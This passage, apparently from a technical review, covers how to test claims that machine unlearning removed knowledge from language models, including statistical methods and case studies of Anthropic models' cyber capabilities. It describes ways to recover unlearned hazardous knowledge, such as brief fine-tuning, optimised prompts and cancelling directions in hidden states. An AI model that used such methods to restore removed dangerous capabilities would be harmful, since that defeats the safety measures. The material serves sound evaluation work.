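They also used patching, replacing the state just before the answer with one from the original wording of the same question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a different item of the same type. Around the middle of the network, the figures were 38% and 36%, so a tester who read only that region could have missed the answer. But a state taken just before the output may contain little more than the answer's first word, and this result does not show where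 the model stores the fact.

### When probe and answers agree or disagree

The table assumes that the tester has a never-trained model, or a good estimate of how one would score.

| Answers | Probe | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| At the floor | At the never-trained level | Convergent evidence of a loss, if the probe passes the checks below |
| At the floor | Above the never-trained level | Information remains, and patching can test whether a model could use it |
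| Above the floor | At the never-trained level | The knowledge remains, and the probe missed it |
| At the floor | Below the never-trained level | The technique has probably disturbed the hidden states |

The first row applies only if the probe decoded the forget-set facts well in the base model and still decodes retained facts in the unlearned model. Decoding the forget-set facts from the unlearned model should also fail across layers, with a nonlinear probe, and for several kinds of prompt.

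Even when a model's answers and a probe of its hidden states both fail to show the knowledge, they may fail for the same reason. RMU scrambles hidden states, which would make both fail even if the parameters still held the facts. Their joint failure is therefore weaker evidence of lost knowledge after RMU than after a technique that doesn't target hidden states. Further training could help distinguish scrambled states from lost knowledge.

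## Can the test itself teach the model what it had lost?

Further training, which testers call relearning, can reveal knowledge that neither a model's answers nor its hidden states show. If a technique has only blocked access to a fact, a little training may undo the block, and training text that omits the fact shouldn't be able to teach it. Testers also use computer searches to find a prompt that makes the model answer correctly again without any change to its parameters.

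A higher score after either procedure has several possible causes. The fact may have survived unlearning. The training text or prompt may have supplied it (information injection). The model may have learned a shortcut that works on this test, or the training may have fixed a general problem with answering questions. Only the first means that unlearning failed to remove the knowledge.

### Recovery from a few examples

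*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported some of the best-known early results. Zephyr-7B answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.9% after RMU. Training the RMU model on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology, raised its accuracy to 61.6%. Training it on five examples from the forget set raised it to 62.4%. Feng and colleagues later mistakenly attributed the 62.4% to training on five retain-set examples. The difference matters because forget-set text is more likely to contain answers to the test questions.

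The gain from retained examples was about 400 extra correct answers, far more than ten passages of general biology could plausibly contain. It also raised the model's score well above the 46% it could get by always picking the longest option. Most of the knowledge therefore probably survived RMU. But Łucki and colleagues did not give the same training to a model that had never learned the material, so they could not measure how much of the gain came from the training itself.

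They also restored the RMU model's score without any training, by cancelling certain directions in its hidden states. The RMU model scored 64.7% when they used the original model to find the directions and up to 54.6% when they did not. In the second case, the original model cannot have supplied any of the answers.

### Can other examples reveal the forgotten facts?

Relearning tests assume that the retained examples contain no information about the forgotten ones. Feng and colleagues checked this by turning TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and training Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. This version of Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it had not been trained on TOFU's invented authors. Training still significantly improved its accuracy on held-out questions, which Feng and colleagues say are about different people.

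They conclude that TOFU contains spurious patterns that connect its authors. For example, one author born in Kuwait City is named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that has learned from other authors that names tend to match birthplaces could guess his birthplace. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* suggests a similar explanation for the correct answers it found in a model trained without the forget set. Some of Phi-1.5's improvement may also have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Training it on questions about an unrelated subject would have separated the two effects.

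O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, hoping that training their filtered models on these papers would make them harder to teach. Instead, the training often raised the models' scores on the biology test. False statements should not teach correct answers, although some true details may have survived the rewriting. The researchers suspect that the papers drew the models' attention to biological concepts and helped them exploit shortcuts.

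Some recoveries are much harder to explain this way. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors and then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the other covered the full names of different authors. The researchers then asked the model for the forgotten authors' full names and accepted only exact answers.

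After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored no names, but the second restored some within a few steps. Only the first set contained the missing names, so teaching cannot explain why the second worked better. The model is also very unlikely to have guessed a full name exactly, so the names had almost certainly survived in it.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by noting that unlearning had made the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" much less likely, but had affected the name itself less. Training on the same phrase with other names made the phrase likely again, and the forgotten name could then follow. When they paraphrased the forget-set questions before unlearning, 50 steps of gradient ascent were enough to prevent any recovery. This may have removed the names, or it may have blocked them in a way that no longer depended on that phrase.

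Format also matters for WMDP. Feng and colleagues compared a model that had unlearned multiple-choice questions with one that had unlearned longer texts, and trained each on retained material in both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. If a model fails to relearn, it may therefore only be because the tester used the wrong format.

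Even meaningless text can partly reverse unlearning. *BLUR* (2025) found some effect from 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a page. When Yoon and colleagues tested questions about Harry Potter, Lorem Ipsum worked about as well as text about the books in one comparison. Lorem Ipsum cannot supply facts about Harry Potter, but Yoon and colleagues measured recovery by word overlap with the base model's answers, so a model that had merely stopped writing gibberish would also have scored higher.

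### How much information can a prompt carry?

An optimised prompt could also contain information about the answers. The one mentioned earlier, which raised the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy to 53.9%, was 100 tokens long. Feng and colleagues compare the information needed to give 55% of the answers on about 1,300 four-option questions with the most that such a prompt could hold:

- answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits
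- prompt: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The 32,000 is roughly the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Because the two totals are close, the researchers argue that the prompt might have supplied the answers.

The first figure is higher than it needs to be. A model that guesses already gets a quarter of the questions right, and a message that can contain errors can be shorter than a list of correct answers. If the correct letters are evenly spread, the theoretical minimum per question is

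2 − H(e) − e · log₂ 3

where e is the share of wrong answers and H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e). For e = 0.45, this gives 0.29 bits, or about 380 bits for 1,300 questions. The prompt has almost four times that capacity, so by this measure the concern is stronger than Feng and colleagues' own figures suggest.

But capacity is only an upper limit, because a search can put answers into a prompt only if it has some access to them. Łucki and colleagues fitted their prompt on six questions, and the answers to six four-option questions contain 12 bits. Their search also used the original model as a reference, which could have added more information, but only through how that model processed those six questions. The unlearned model would also have had to decode hundreds of answers from a string that nobody had trained it to read.

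A shortcut is a more realistic worry, and counting bits cannot rule it out because a shortcut takes very few. The instruction "choose the longest option", for example, is only four words long. Other models got 50% to 55% of the questions right using only clues in the options, about the same as the RMU model with the optimised prompt.

Feng and colleagues also tried to demonstrate injection directly. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B until it overfitted to the WMDP biology test, then used seven questions to optimise a prompt on that copy. When they gave the prompt to the ordinary model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

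A rise of 13.9 points on over 1,200 questions is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the prompt contained answers. The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so the prompt may have helped it use biology it already knew, or pushed it towards a shortcut. One way to check whether the prompt supplied answers would have been to optimise a second prompt in the same way on a copy that had not memorised the test. If both prompts raised accuracy equally, memorised answers would not be the explanation. The experiment is also limited as evidence about Łucki and colleagues' result, because its prompt came from a model that had memorised the test, while their reference model knew biology but had not been trained on the test.

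### The never-trained control

A tester can measure all these effects together by giving the same training or prompt to a model that never had the knowledge. Whatever that model gains must come from the test, because it had nothing to recover.

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are close to this ideal for dangerous biology. The researchers trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. They report that the models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had. The text contained the missing knowledge, so the models could have learned some of it. The result shows that a model without the knowledge needs a lot of training to acquire it, so recovery within a few dozen steps would be strong evidence that another model still had it.

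Training on general Wikipedia text gives a cleaner comparison. It left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking in a model that had been trained on the biology. The text therefore evidently hadn't taught the answers, and the circuit-broken model must have kept much of its knowledge.

The filtered models also show that an optimised intervention can mislead a tester. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the hidden states that would make a model answer 32 held-out questions correctly. These changes raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but failed under cloze scoring. The researchers suspect the models had found general shortcuts for multiple-choice questions. Someone who had tried this only on an unlearned model could have reported the gain as recovered knowledge.

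Putting the answer in the prompt is the extreme case of injection. O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 abstracts of biology papers to generate 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did badly. A lack of stored facts cannot explain those poor scores, because the prompt contained the answer. An open-book test can therefore reveal that a technique disrupts a model's ability to read about a topic. No model in the study withstood further training combined with the abstracts, so missing knowledge gives limited protection when a user can look things up.

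Developers rarely have a version of a large model that was never trained on the facts being tested. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) reduce the need for one by choosing facts that give no clues to each other. They make a model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. They count a fact as removed only if the parameters contain no information about which answer was correct. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned model should be the same, apart from the randomness of training.

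To check that the training didn't reveal the held-out answers, they invented random names and birth years and gave the same training to a model that had never seen them. Its best accuracy on the held-out birth years was 31.2%. A model that only guessed could get close to that, because each test had only 157 questions and the figure is the best result from several settings.

For facts learned in ordinary pretraining, their recovery rate was at least 88% for all three techniques they tested, including RMU. They calculate it as

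recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same training

This ratio is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 75%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 66%, which is 82% of the original's advantage over chance. A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of at least 25% by guessing. The rates below 35% that Deeb and Roger found for two techniques on the invented birthdays may therefore mean that the loss was nearly complete. They warn that facts from a brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

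The retraining test can also miss hidden knowledge. It worked in one check, where researchers deliberately hid birthdays in a model and retraining raised accuracy on birthdays left out of the retraining from 35% to 83%. But if a technique hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

### Comparing relearning curves

Any capable model will learn the forget set with enough training, so the useful evidence is how fast it learns. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how much existing knowledge helps. They taught Llama-3.1-8B the identifiers of 800 medical terms and classed a fact as latent if the model gave the right identifier at least once in 50 attempts before training. The model learned latent facts in 2.9 passes through the data on average, and the others in 11.4. The gap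 in final scores was proportionally smaller, as the model had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the others after 20 passes.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi plotted the share of facts learned by each pass, using the methods medical researchers apply to survival times. A tester could draw the same curves for an unlearned model and a never-trained one. On multiple-choice questions, it would make sense to count a fact as learned only after several correct answers in a row, because a lucky guess could otherwise be recorded as learning.

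*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar comparison on TOFU. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training relearned the forget set faster than a retrained model learned it. However, the curves show each model's gain from its own starting score, and equal gains from different starting scores can mean different things. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models with nearly the same accuracy before relearning.

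The starting scores often cannot be matched, because some unlearning techniques push a model below the level of one that never trained on the material. In that case, the final scores are more informative than the gains. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites a suitable criterion from research on image models: after the same further training, the unlearned model should not do better than the retrained one. The invented figures below show percentage accuracy on forget-set questions.

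| Model | Before | After brief training on unrelated text | After long training on the forget topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained | 34 | 35 | 46 |
| Unlearned A | 26 | 35 | 47 |
| Unlearned B | 34 | 58 | 66 |
| Unlearned C | 26 | 27 | 36 |

Model A gains 9 points after training on unrelated text but only catches up with the never-trained model, so the training probably only repaired its ability to answer questions. Model B ends far above the never-trained model after the same training, which is good evidence that it kept the knowledge. Model C stays below the never-trained model throughout, which looks like the most thorough removal, but the technique may have made the model harder to train.

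A model can be slow to relearn something it has only suppressed. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar and then suppressed some of its rules. The networks took longer to relearn the simplest rules than a new network took to learn them, because the training first had to undo the suppression. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, unlearned models recovered less than the retrained model on handwritten digits but more on faces.

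Relearning speed is even harder to interpret when a technique is designed to slow relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes the delay as a measure of unlearning and builds a technique to increase it. A long delay might then mean only that the model has become harder to train. Deeb and Roger tested one technique meant to prevent fine-tuning and still recovered the knowledge after trying many more training settings.

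The choice of training text can also change which technique looks better. Fan and colleagues found that techniques such as NPO generally resisted training on part of the forget set better, while techniques such as RMU resisted training on unrelated tasks better. A tester therefore needs at least one curve for each kind of training text.

Comparing the curves also requires equal numbers of training steps. Yoon and colleagues found that *BLUR* had given larger text collections more steps, which made text on the forgotten topic look more effective than it was. They report the best score reached within a fixed number of steps, since recovery can peak and then fade. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, so the never-trained model's score must also be its best within the same number of steps.

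### Stating an injection budget

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add. They leave open how to measure it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure that a tester can calculate from ordinary training records:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th training answer using the model's predictions just before it trains on that answer, n is the number of training answers, and L is the average number of bits the final model needs for a new answer of the same kind. Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much generally useful information the model has absorbed.

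Suppose a tester trains a model on 200 retained multiple-choice questions. Encoding the answers takes 300 bits in total, and the final model needs 1.2 bits for each new answer. The EDL is therefore 300 − (200 × 1.2) = 60 bits. The 300 bits also limit how much information the model could have gained from the training answers. Raising a model from guessing to 55% accuracy on 1,300 independent questions takes about 380 bits, so training on those answers alone could not have produced that improvement.

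The limit covers only the answers, and the wording of the questions may give away facts too. If the tester trains the model on whole passages, the limit has to include every token. Ten passages of 500 tokens, at 3 bits per token, contain 15,000 bits, ten times as much as the optimised prompt could hold. But ten passages that someone chose without looking at the test are less likely to give away its answers than a prompt fitted to part of the test. An estimate of how much the material could teach the model therefore has to consider its source as well as its size.

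A model can learn a shortcut even within a very small budget. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can settle which of many possible rules applies, and that learning a format can produce a quick early improvement without any new ability. A bit count can make it implausible that the test taught hundreds of separate facts, but measuring how much a shortcut or a familiar format contributed requires a comparison with the never-trained model.

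A usable statement might read: "We trained both models for at most 100 steps on 200 retained questions, whose answers contain 300 bits. We used no forget-set answers to choose the questions or settings. The never-trained model rose from 34% to 37% and the unlearned model from 34% to 58%." A reader could then attribute about 3 points of the unlearned model's 24-point rise to the test and most of the other 21 to knowledge it had kept.

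## How strong a claim of removal does the evidence allow?

A developer who says a model has lost a capability could be making any of several claims, which require very different amounts of evidence. The table lists four, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it requires | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The score fell in one format | Scores from before and after, on the same questions with the same scorer | A repeat of the test in which the fall is no larger than chance variation |
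| The score fell across a stated sample of formats | A score below a preset limit in every format, and little change on topics the model should keep | One format with a score above its limit |
| The ability did not return within a stated effort | Prompt searches, probes and relearning up to a stated budget, with a never-trained model for comparison | A recovery within that budget that the never-trained model does not match |
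| The model cannot be told from a never-trained one | Differences below a stated margin in answers, internal states and relearning curves | A repeatable difference above the margin, in either direction |

RMU's results on Zephyr-7B support the weakest claim, that the model performs worse in the format tested, because its biology accuracy fell sharply when testers scored its answers by letter. The claim that the capability takes much effort to recover fails, because brief relearning restored most of the score.

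A claim that a capability can't be recovered with a given effort also has to state how much effort was tried. If a tester recovers nothing in 100 training steps and someone else succeeds in 10,000, the tester's statement is still true but much less reassuring. Tests of what a model can do normally give lower bounds on its capability. Anthropic uses that term for outside testers' results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its published document about the model's tests), because the model's performance kept rising up to the token limit. A lower bound is enough to warn that a model is dangerous, but a claim of removal needs an upper bound, and a failed search provides one only for searches of a similar kind and size.

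Matching a never-trained model is a different standard from scoring near chance. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, models retrained without the forget set still answered 77% to 85% of its questions correctly, because they could work out many answers from other knowledge. An unlearned model with the same scores would meet the first standard but fail a 30% limit. The never-trained score is the right target for erasing the influence of certain data, but a developer who wants to keep dangerous answers from users may need a lower one.

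### Why "no different from chance" is weak evidence

Suppose an unlearned model answers 27 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Guessing would give 25 on average, and the difference is not statistically significant, so the developer reports that the model performs at chance.

At the usual 5% level, however, only a score of 33 or more would have been significantly above chance. A model that still knew a tenth of the answers and guessed the rest would average 32.5, so the test would fail to detect that knowledge about half the time. A smaller test would miss it more often, which gives developers an incentive to ask fewer questions. Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even slight knowledge can produce a significant result. On 5,000 questions, a score of 27% is significantly above chance, even though it corresponds to knowing less than 3% of the answers.

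Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Drug regulators use it to check that a generic medicine is absorbed like the original. The tester starts from the assumption that the model's true accuracy is too high, and has to reject that assumption with data:

1. Before the test, set a limit, the accuracy at which the capability would no longer count as removed.
2. Measure the accuracy p on n questions.
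3. Calculate the upper bound, p + 1.645 · √(p(1 − p)/n). The factor 1.645 leaves a 5% chance of error on the upper side.
4. Claim removal only if the upper bound is below the limit.

Suppose the limit is 30% and a model scores 27%. On a test of 868 questions, the upper bound on its accuracy is about 29.5%, so it passes. On a test of 100 questions, the same score gives an upper bound of about 34%, so it fails. An honest developer now benefits from using more questions, and a model can no longer pass because the test is too small to detect the remaining capability.

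The limit should be chosen as carefully as the number of questions. On four-option questions, a score of 30% corresponds to knowing one answer in 15 and guessing the rest. But on the robust WMDP biology set, which has 868 questions, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 35%. A model that scored 27% on that set would pass the test, yet score about 8 points below a model that lacked the knowledge.

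If a never-trained model is available, the tester can test for equivalence by setting a margin on both sides of its score and checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two models lies within that margin. If both models score about 35% on 868 questions, the interval extends 3.8 points either way, so with a 5-point margin they pass only if their observed scores differ by no more than 1.2 points. Two models with the same true accuracy would need about 1,560 questions to have an 80% chance of passing, more than the 1,273 in the WMDP biology set. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces that number, because both tend to get the same questions wrong.

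### Zero leaks in 300 trials

For free answers that nobody could plausibly guess, such as a full name, a tester can count leaks instead of measuring accuracy. If each answer leaks the fact with probability p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest leak rate that is still compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero leaks in 300 trials are consistent with a leak rate of up to about 1%. If the scorer misses a fifth of all leaks, that upper bound rises to about 1.25%.

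Users can ask more than once, and at a leak rate of 1% per answer, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate per answer would have to be under 0.01%, and showing this would take about 30,000 trials without a leak.

The formula assumes that trials are independent and sampled from the kind of use the claim covers. Three hundred answers to one question give a good estimate for that question but very little information about other facts. Asking about 300 facts once each could miss a few that the model reveals often. Neither design accounts for a user who searches for the prompt that works best.

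### Why does every format have to pass?

A claim that a model has lost knowledge has to hold in every format, including where the cross-format leakage matrix shows the most leakage.

Requiring a model to pass in every format does not make a false pass more likely. A model whose true accuracy is above the limit in one format has at most a 5% chance of passing there, so its chance of passing everywhere is no higher. However, the requirement does make a model with no remaining knowledge more likely to fail. If such a model has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it passes all four only 66% of the time. The remedy is to ask more questions in each format rather than to allow one failure.

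A tester who searches many formats for signs of knowledge may find one by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a model that knows nothing about the subject will produce at least one significant result 64% of the time. Before counting a positive result as evidence of remaining knowledge, the tester needs to repeat it on new questions, check that the prompt did not supply the answer, and give the same prompt to a model that was never trained on the subject.

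A single verified leak outweighs many failures to find one. Suppose a model that still has a fact reveals it in 30% of formats, while a model without the fact would guess it once in a thousand tries. Each failure is then about 0.7 times as likely if the model has the fact as if it doesn't, so ten independent failures favour absence by 35 to 1. One correct answer favours presence by 300 to 1, so the combined evidence still favours presence by more than 8 to 1.

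In practice the failures are weaker evidence than this, because they are rarely independent. A trained refusal, for example, could block all ten formats at once. A leaked answer is also weaker evidence when it is easy to guess. A correct letter on a four-option question favours presence by at most 4 to 1, so one correct letter is not enough to establish that the model still has the knowledge. A leaked fact also shows only that this fact survived, so it would not refute a developer's claim that at most 2% of the forget set remained accessible.

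### Treating formats as a random sample

Testers usually pick formats because they are familiar or easy to score. Strictly, their results apply only to those formats. A tester could instead list many possible formats, such as every combination of 20 languages, 30 phrasings and several tasks, and test a random sample of them. The results would support a claim about the whole list.

If all k sampled formats pass, the formula for zero leaks also gives an upper bound on the share of formats in the list that would fail.

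| Formats drawn, all passed | Share of the list that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A model that passes in four formats could still fail in more than half of the formats on the list. Most of the experiments in earlier sections used fewer than ten formats, so even random sampling would have provided little evidence about the untested ones.

Random sampling of formats also gives an upper bound on scores across the whole list. Suppose a model scores 26%, 27%, 28% and 39% in four formats, with 868 questions in each. The average is 30%, with an upper bound of about 31% for these four formats alone. The upper bound is about 37% for the average over the whole list and about 46% for the next format drawn from it. These last two bounds assume that scores follow a bell curve across formats, which four scores cannot confirm. Asking more questions in each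 format would barely lower them, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few formats.

This kind of sample suits a claim about ordinary use, especially if the list comes from real users' requests. It's less suitable for a claim about misuse, since someone who wants the answer will look for the format most likely to produce it rather than pick one at random. Neither claim covers formats missing from the list.

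### The validity-gated audit

All these calculations take the scores at face value. The audit in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* adds three checks that an experiment has to pass before anyone interprets its results:

- *Conditioning.* The original model must have learned the forget set. Its accuracy there must be at least 15 points above that of a model retrained without it, the two must be within 3 points of each other on retained questions, and no forget question may have a duplicate in the retain set.
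- *Measurement.* The scorer must separate right answers from wrong ones.
- *Execution.* The training code must do what the researchers intended.

Each check exposed a failure that would not have shown up in the final scores. MMBench, a benchmark of questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. Splitting it at random puts copies of about half the forget questions into the retain set, so the model keeps training on material it is supposed to lose. A lenient scorer accepted any answer that contained the correct letter. When the prompt left out the answer options, this scorer gave an untrained model 87% using the correct answer key and 84% using a deliberately wrong one. The researchers also put two old coding errors back into the training program. Memorisation of the forget set produced a gain of 31 points with correct code, 2 points with one error and none with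 the other. Both faulty versions finished without an error message.

The 15-point threshold is about three standard errors for a test of 100 questions. One combination of model and benchmark missed the threshold by one point, and the researchers excluded that combination rather than change the rule after seeing the result.

They then produced 234 unlearned models, using six techniques at three learning rates, and compared each with a retrained model. In 64 of them, accuracy on retained questions fell below 70%. Of the other 170, 132 (78%) scored closer to the retrained model than the original model did. But in 159 of the 170 (94%), unlearning had moved the internal activations farther from the retrained model's. A tester who checked only accuracy would count many of these models as successes, but their activations give reason to doubt that they resemble a model never trained on the removed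 material.

It is hard to draw a firm conclusion from the 94%, though. Each setting had only one retrained model, so the study does not show how far apart two would be. The researchers also note that distance in activations grows with the size of an update. A large distance may therefore reflect how much a technique changed the model rather than what knowledge remains.

The learning rate mattered as much as the technique. At the highest rate on MMBench, the lower a technique's forget-set accuracy, the further its scores were from the retrained model's. Strong updates had pushed accuracy far below the retrained level and damaged retained knowledge. A comparison at a single learning rate could have made the worst technique look best.

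In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on several orders of the answer options, so that the models learned the content of each answer and not just its position. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, unlearned models missed some forget questions in the original order but answered 25% of those correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the retrained model. This gap is weak evidence of hidden knowledge because the retrained model had missed only 18 questions, so its 6% is a single question, and the upper bound on its true rate is about 24%. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%. The researchers do not offer the audit as proof of erasure.

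### Did Anthropic reduce the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning its ability to find and exploit software flaws. A week earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and it wanted to try new safeguards on a weaker model first.

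Read literally, the sentence describes an attempt but no result. Bathgate went further in a trade press article, *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. He wrote that Anthropic had "toned down" the model's cyber uses, although he also discussed what might follow if the approach proved successful.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi summarised the cyber results from the model's system card. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles. CyberGym asks a model to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. In the Firefox 147 test, the model receives a set of crashes from an old version of the browser and tries to turn one into a working attack. The figures are percentages, measured with outside safeguards switched off.

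| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| CyberGym | 74 | 73 | 83 |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 0.8 | 1.2 | 72 |

Chance could explain any shortfall of Opus 4.7 against its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on these tests. The CyberGym gap is 0.7 points before rounding, on 1,507 tasks, and the Firefox percentages represent three exploits against two in 250 trials. Opus 4.7 did better on partial success in the Firefox test, where the model gains some control without completing the attack. thezvi gives 45.2% for Opus 4.7 and 22.8% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, combines partial and full success and gives Opus 4.7 only 35.2%, which would still be a rise from Opus 4.6.

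Even the small CyberGym gap depends on how Anthropic ran the test. According to a footnote to the announcement, Opus 4.6 originally scored 66.6%. Anthropic raised this to 73.8% after changing the settings of its harness, the software that runs a model through the test, to bring out more of the model's ability. This 7.2-point increase is ten times the difference between the two models. Compared with the old score for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 would have appeared to gain 6.5 points.

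The word "differentially" implies a loss relative to other abilities, so it is better to compare changes in cyber scores with changes in other skills. Opus 4.7 improved at programming in general. The company behind the coding tool Cursor reported that Opus 4.7 solved over 70% of the tasks on the company's own benchmark, compared with 58% for Opus 4.6. If cyber scores usually rise with programming scores, flat cyber scores could mean that the effort held them back. They could also mean that the effort did nothing and that these tests left little room for improvement, which is clearly a problem with Cybench at 96%. Partial exploits in Firefox did increase, which is consistent with a weak effect or none.

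Settling this would require a second version of Opus 4.7 that Anthropic had trained in the same way but without trying to reduce the capability. Opus 4.6 is a poor substitute because it differs from Opus 4.7 in many other ways. The announcement gives no scores for such a version, so it does not support even the weakest claim in the table at the start of this section.

### A weaker model has not necessarily lost anything

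Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) treats the large gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as a difference in overall performance. That is a better reading than attributing the gap to the experiment, because Opus 4.6, the earlier model, trailed Mythos Preview by almost the same amounts. Measuring a loss requires comparing a model with itself before the intervention, or with an otherwise identical model that did not undergo it, rather than with a stronger model.

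The size of such a gap also depends on the test. Opus 4.7 is 4 points behind Mythos Preview on Cybench and about 71 points behind on full Firefox exploits. The research group Epoch AI found that nearly saturated benchmarks had similarly hidden how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. A real loss of capability could also go unnoticed on a test where scores are near the ceiling.

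The Firefox figure depends heavily on two bugs. Anthropic found that almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used them, whichever crash it started from. According to *Firefox 147*, an unofficial transcription of the charts in the system card, Mythos Preview produced full exploits in only 4.4% of trials when those bugs were removed, although it still made at least partial progress in 85.2%. The 250 trials therefore provide much less evidence about full exploits than 250 independent trials would. Making a model forget two bugs could lower its score on this test by more than 60 points without reducing its general skill.

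Safeguards can produce an even larger apparent loss. With them switched on, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score dropped from 73.1% to 7.1%, and Opus 4.8's from 78.8% to 1.0%. The models still have the ability; the scores dropped because classifiers monitor the exchange and block certain requests. Anthropic lets approved security professionals apply for exemptions. The 7.1% fairly measures what an ordinary user could get from the product in this test, which may be what matters for misuse, but it isn't evidence that the capability was removed.

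### Claude Opus 5 and the gap between finding and exploiting flaws

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its skill to general improvement. It also reports that Opus 5 finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but is clearly worse at exploiting them. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test on about 830 entry points in open-source programs, a model must find a flaw without hints and then build an attack on it.

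| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any success (%) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits (number) | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, any success (%) | 68.8 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| Firefox 147, full exploit (%) | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 |

Nothing was removed from Opus 5, yet this profile resembles the result a tester would hope for after a precise removal, with one ability nearly intact and its neighbour much lower. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 on every measure, and its rate of full Firefox exploits rose almost sixfold, so leaving out targeted training evidently did not keep the ability from growing.

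Finding flaws and exploiting them may not be separate abilities here. Producing an exploit is harder than causing a crash, and two models that differ in a single ability can score alike on an easy task and far apart on a hard one. The scores that count any success may also have reached a ceiling. If a tenth of the Firefox trials start from crashes that no model could use, the maximum is 90%, which Mythos 5 has reached. The Firefox test also supplies the crashes, so success at the lower level measures partial control more than the ability to find flaws. OSS-Fuzz is better evidence of that ability.

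The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 in another format, cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Opus 5 completed one range in eight of ten attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks. The ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so breaking into them probably depends less on developing new exploits. A developer who presented the Firefox gap as a safety margin would have to explain why it did not appear on the ranges.

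### What a report on removal should state

To judge which claim the evidence supports, a reader needs the following:

- The exact claim, and whether it concerns the model itself or a product with filters around it.
- The model's scores before the technique, in every format, as proof that it had the capability. If the technique was part of ordinary training, a twin trained without it takes the place of the earlier model.
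- Every strength of the technique that the developer tried, and how many separate runs each result comes from.
- The formats and languages, who chose them, and whether the choice came before or after the first results.
- The number of questions, and a check for duplicates between the forget and retain sets.
- The scoring rule, with its error rates on answers known to be right and wrong, including some from the unlearned model.
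- The limit or margin, fixed in advance, and the upper bound in each format. An average may accompany these figures but not replace them.
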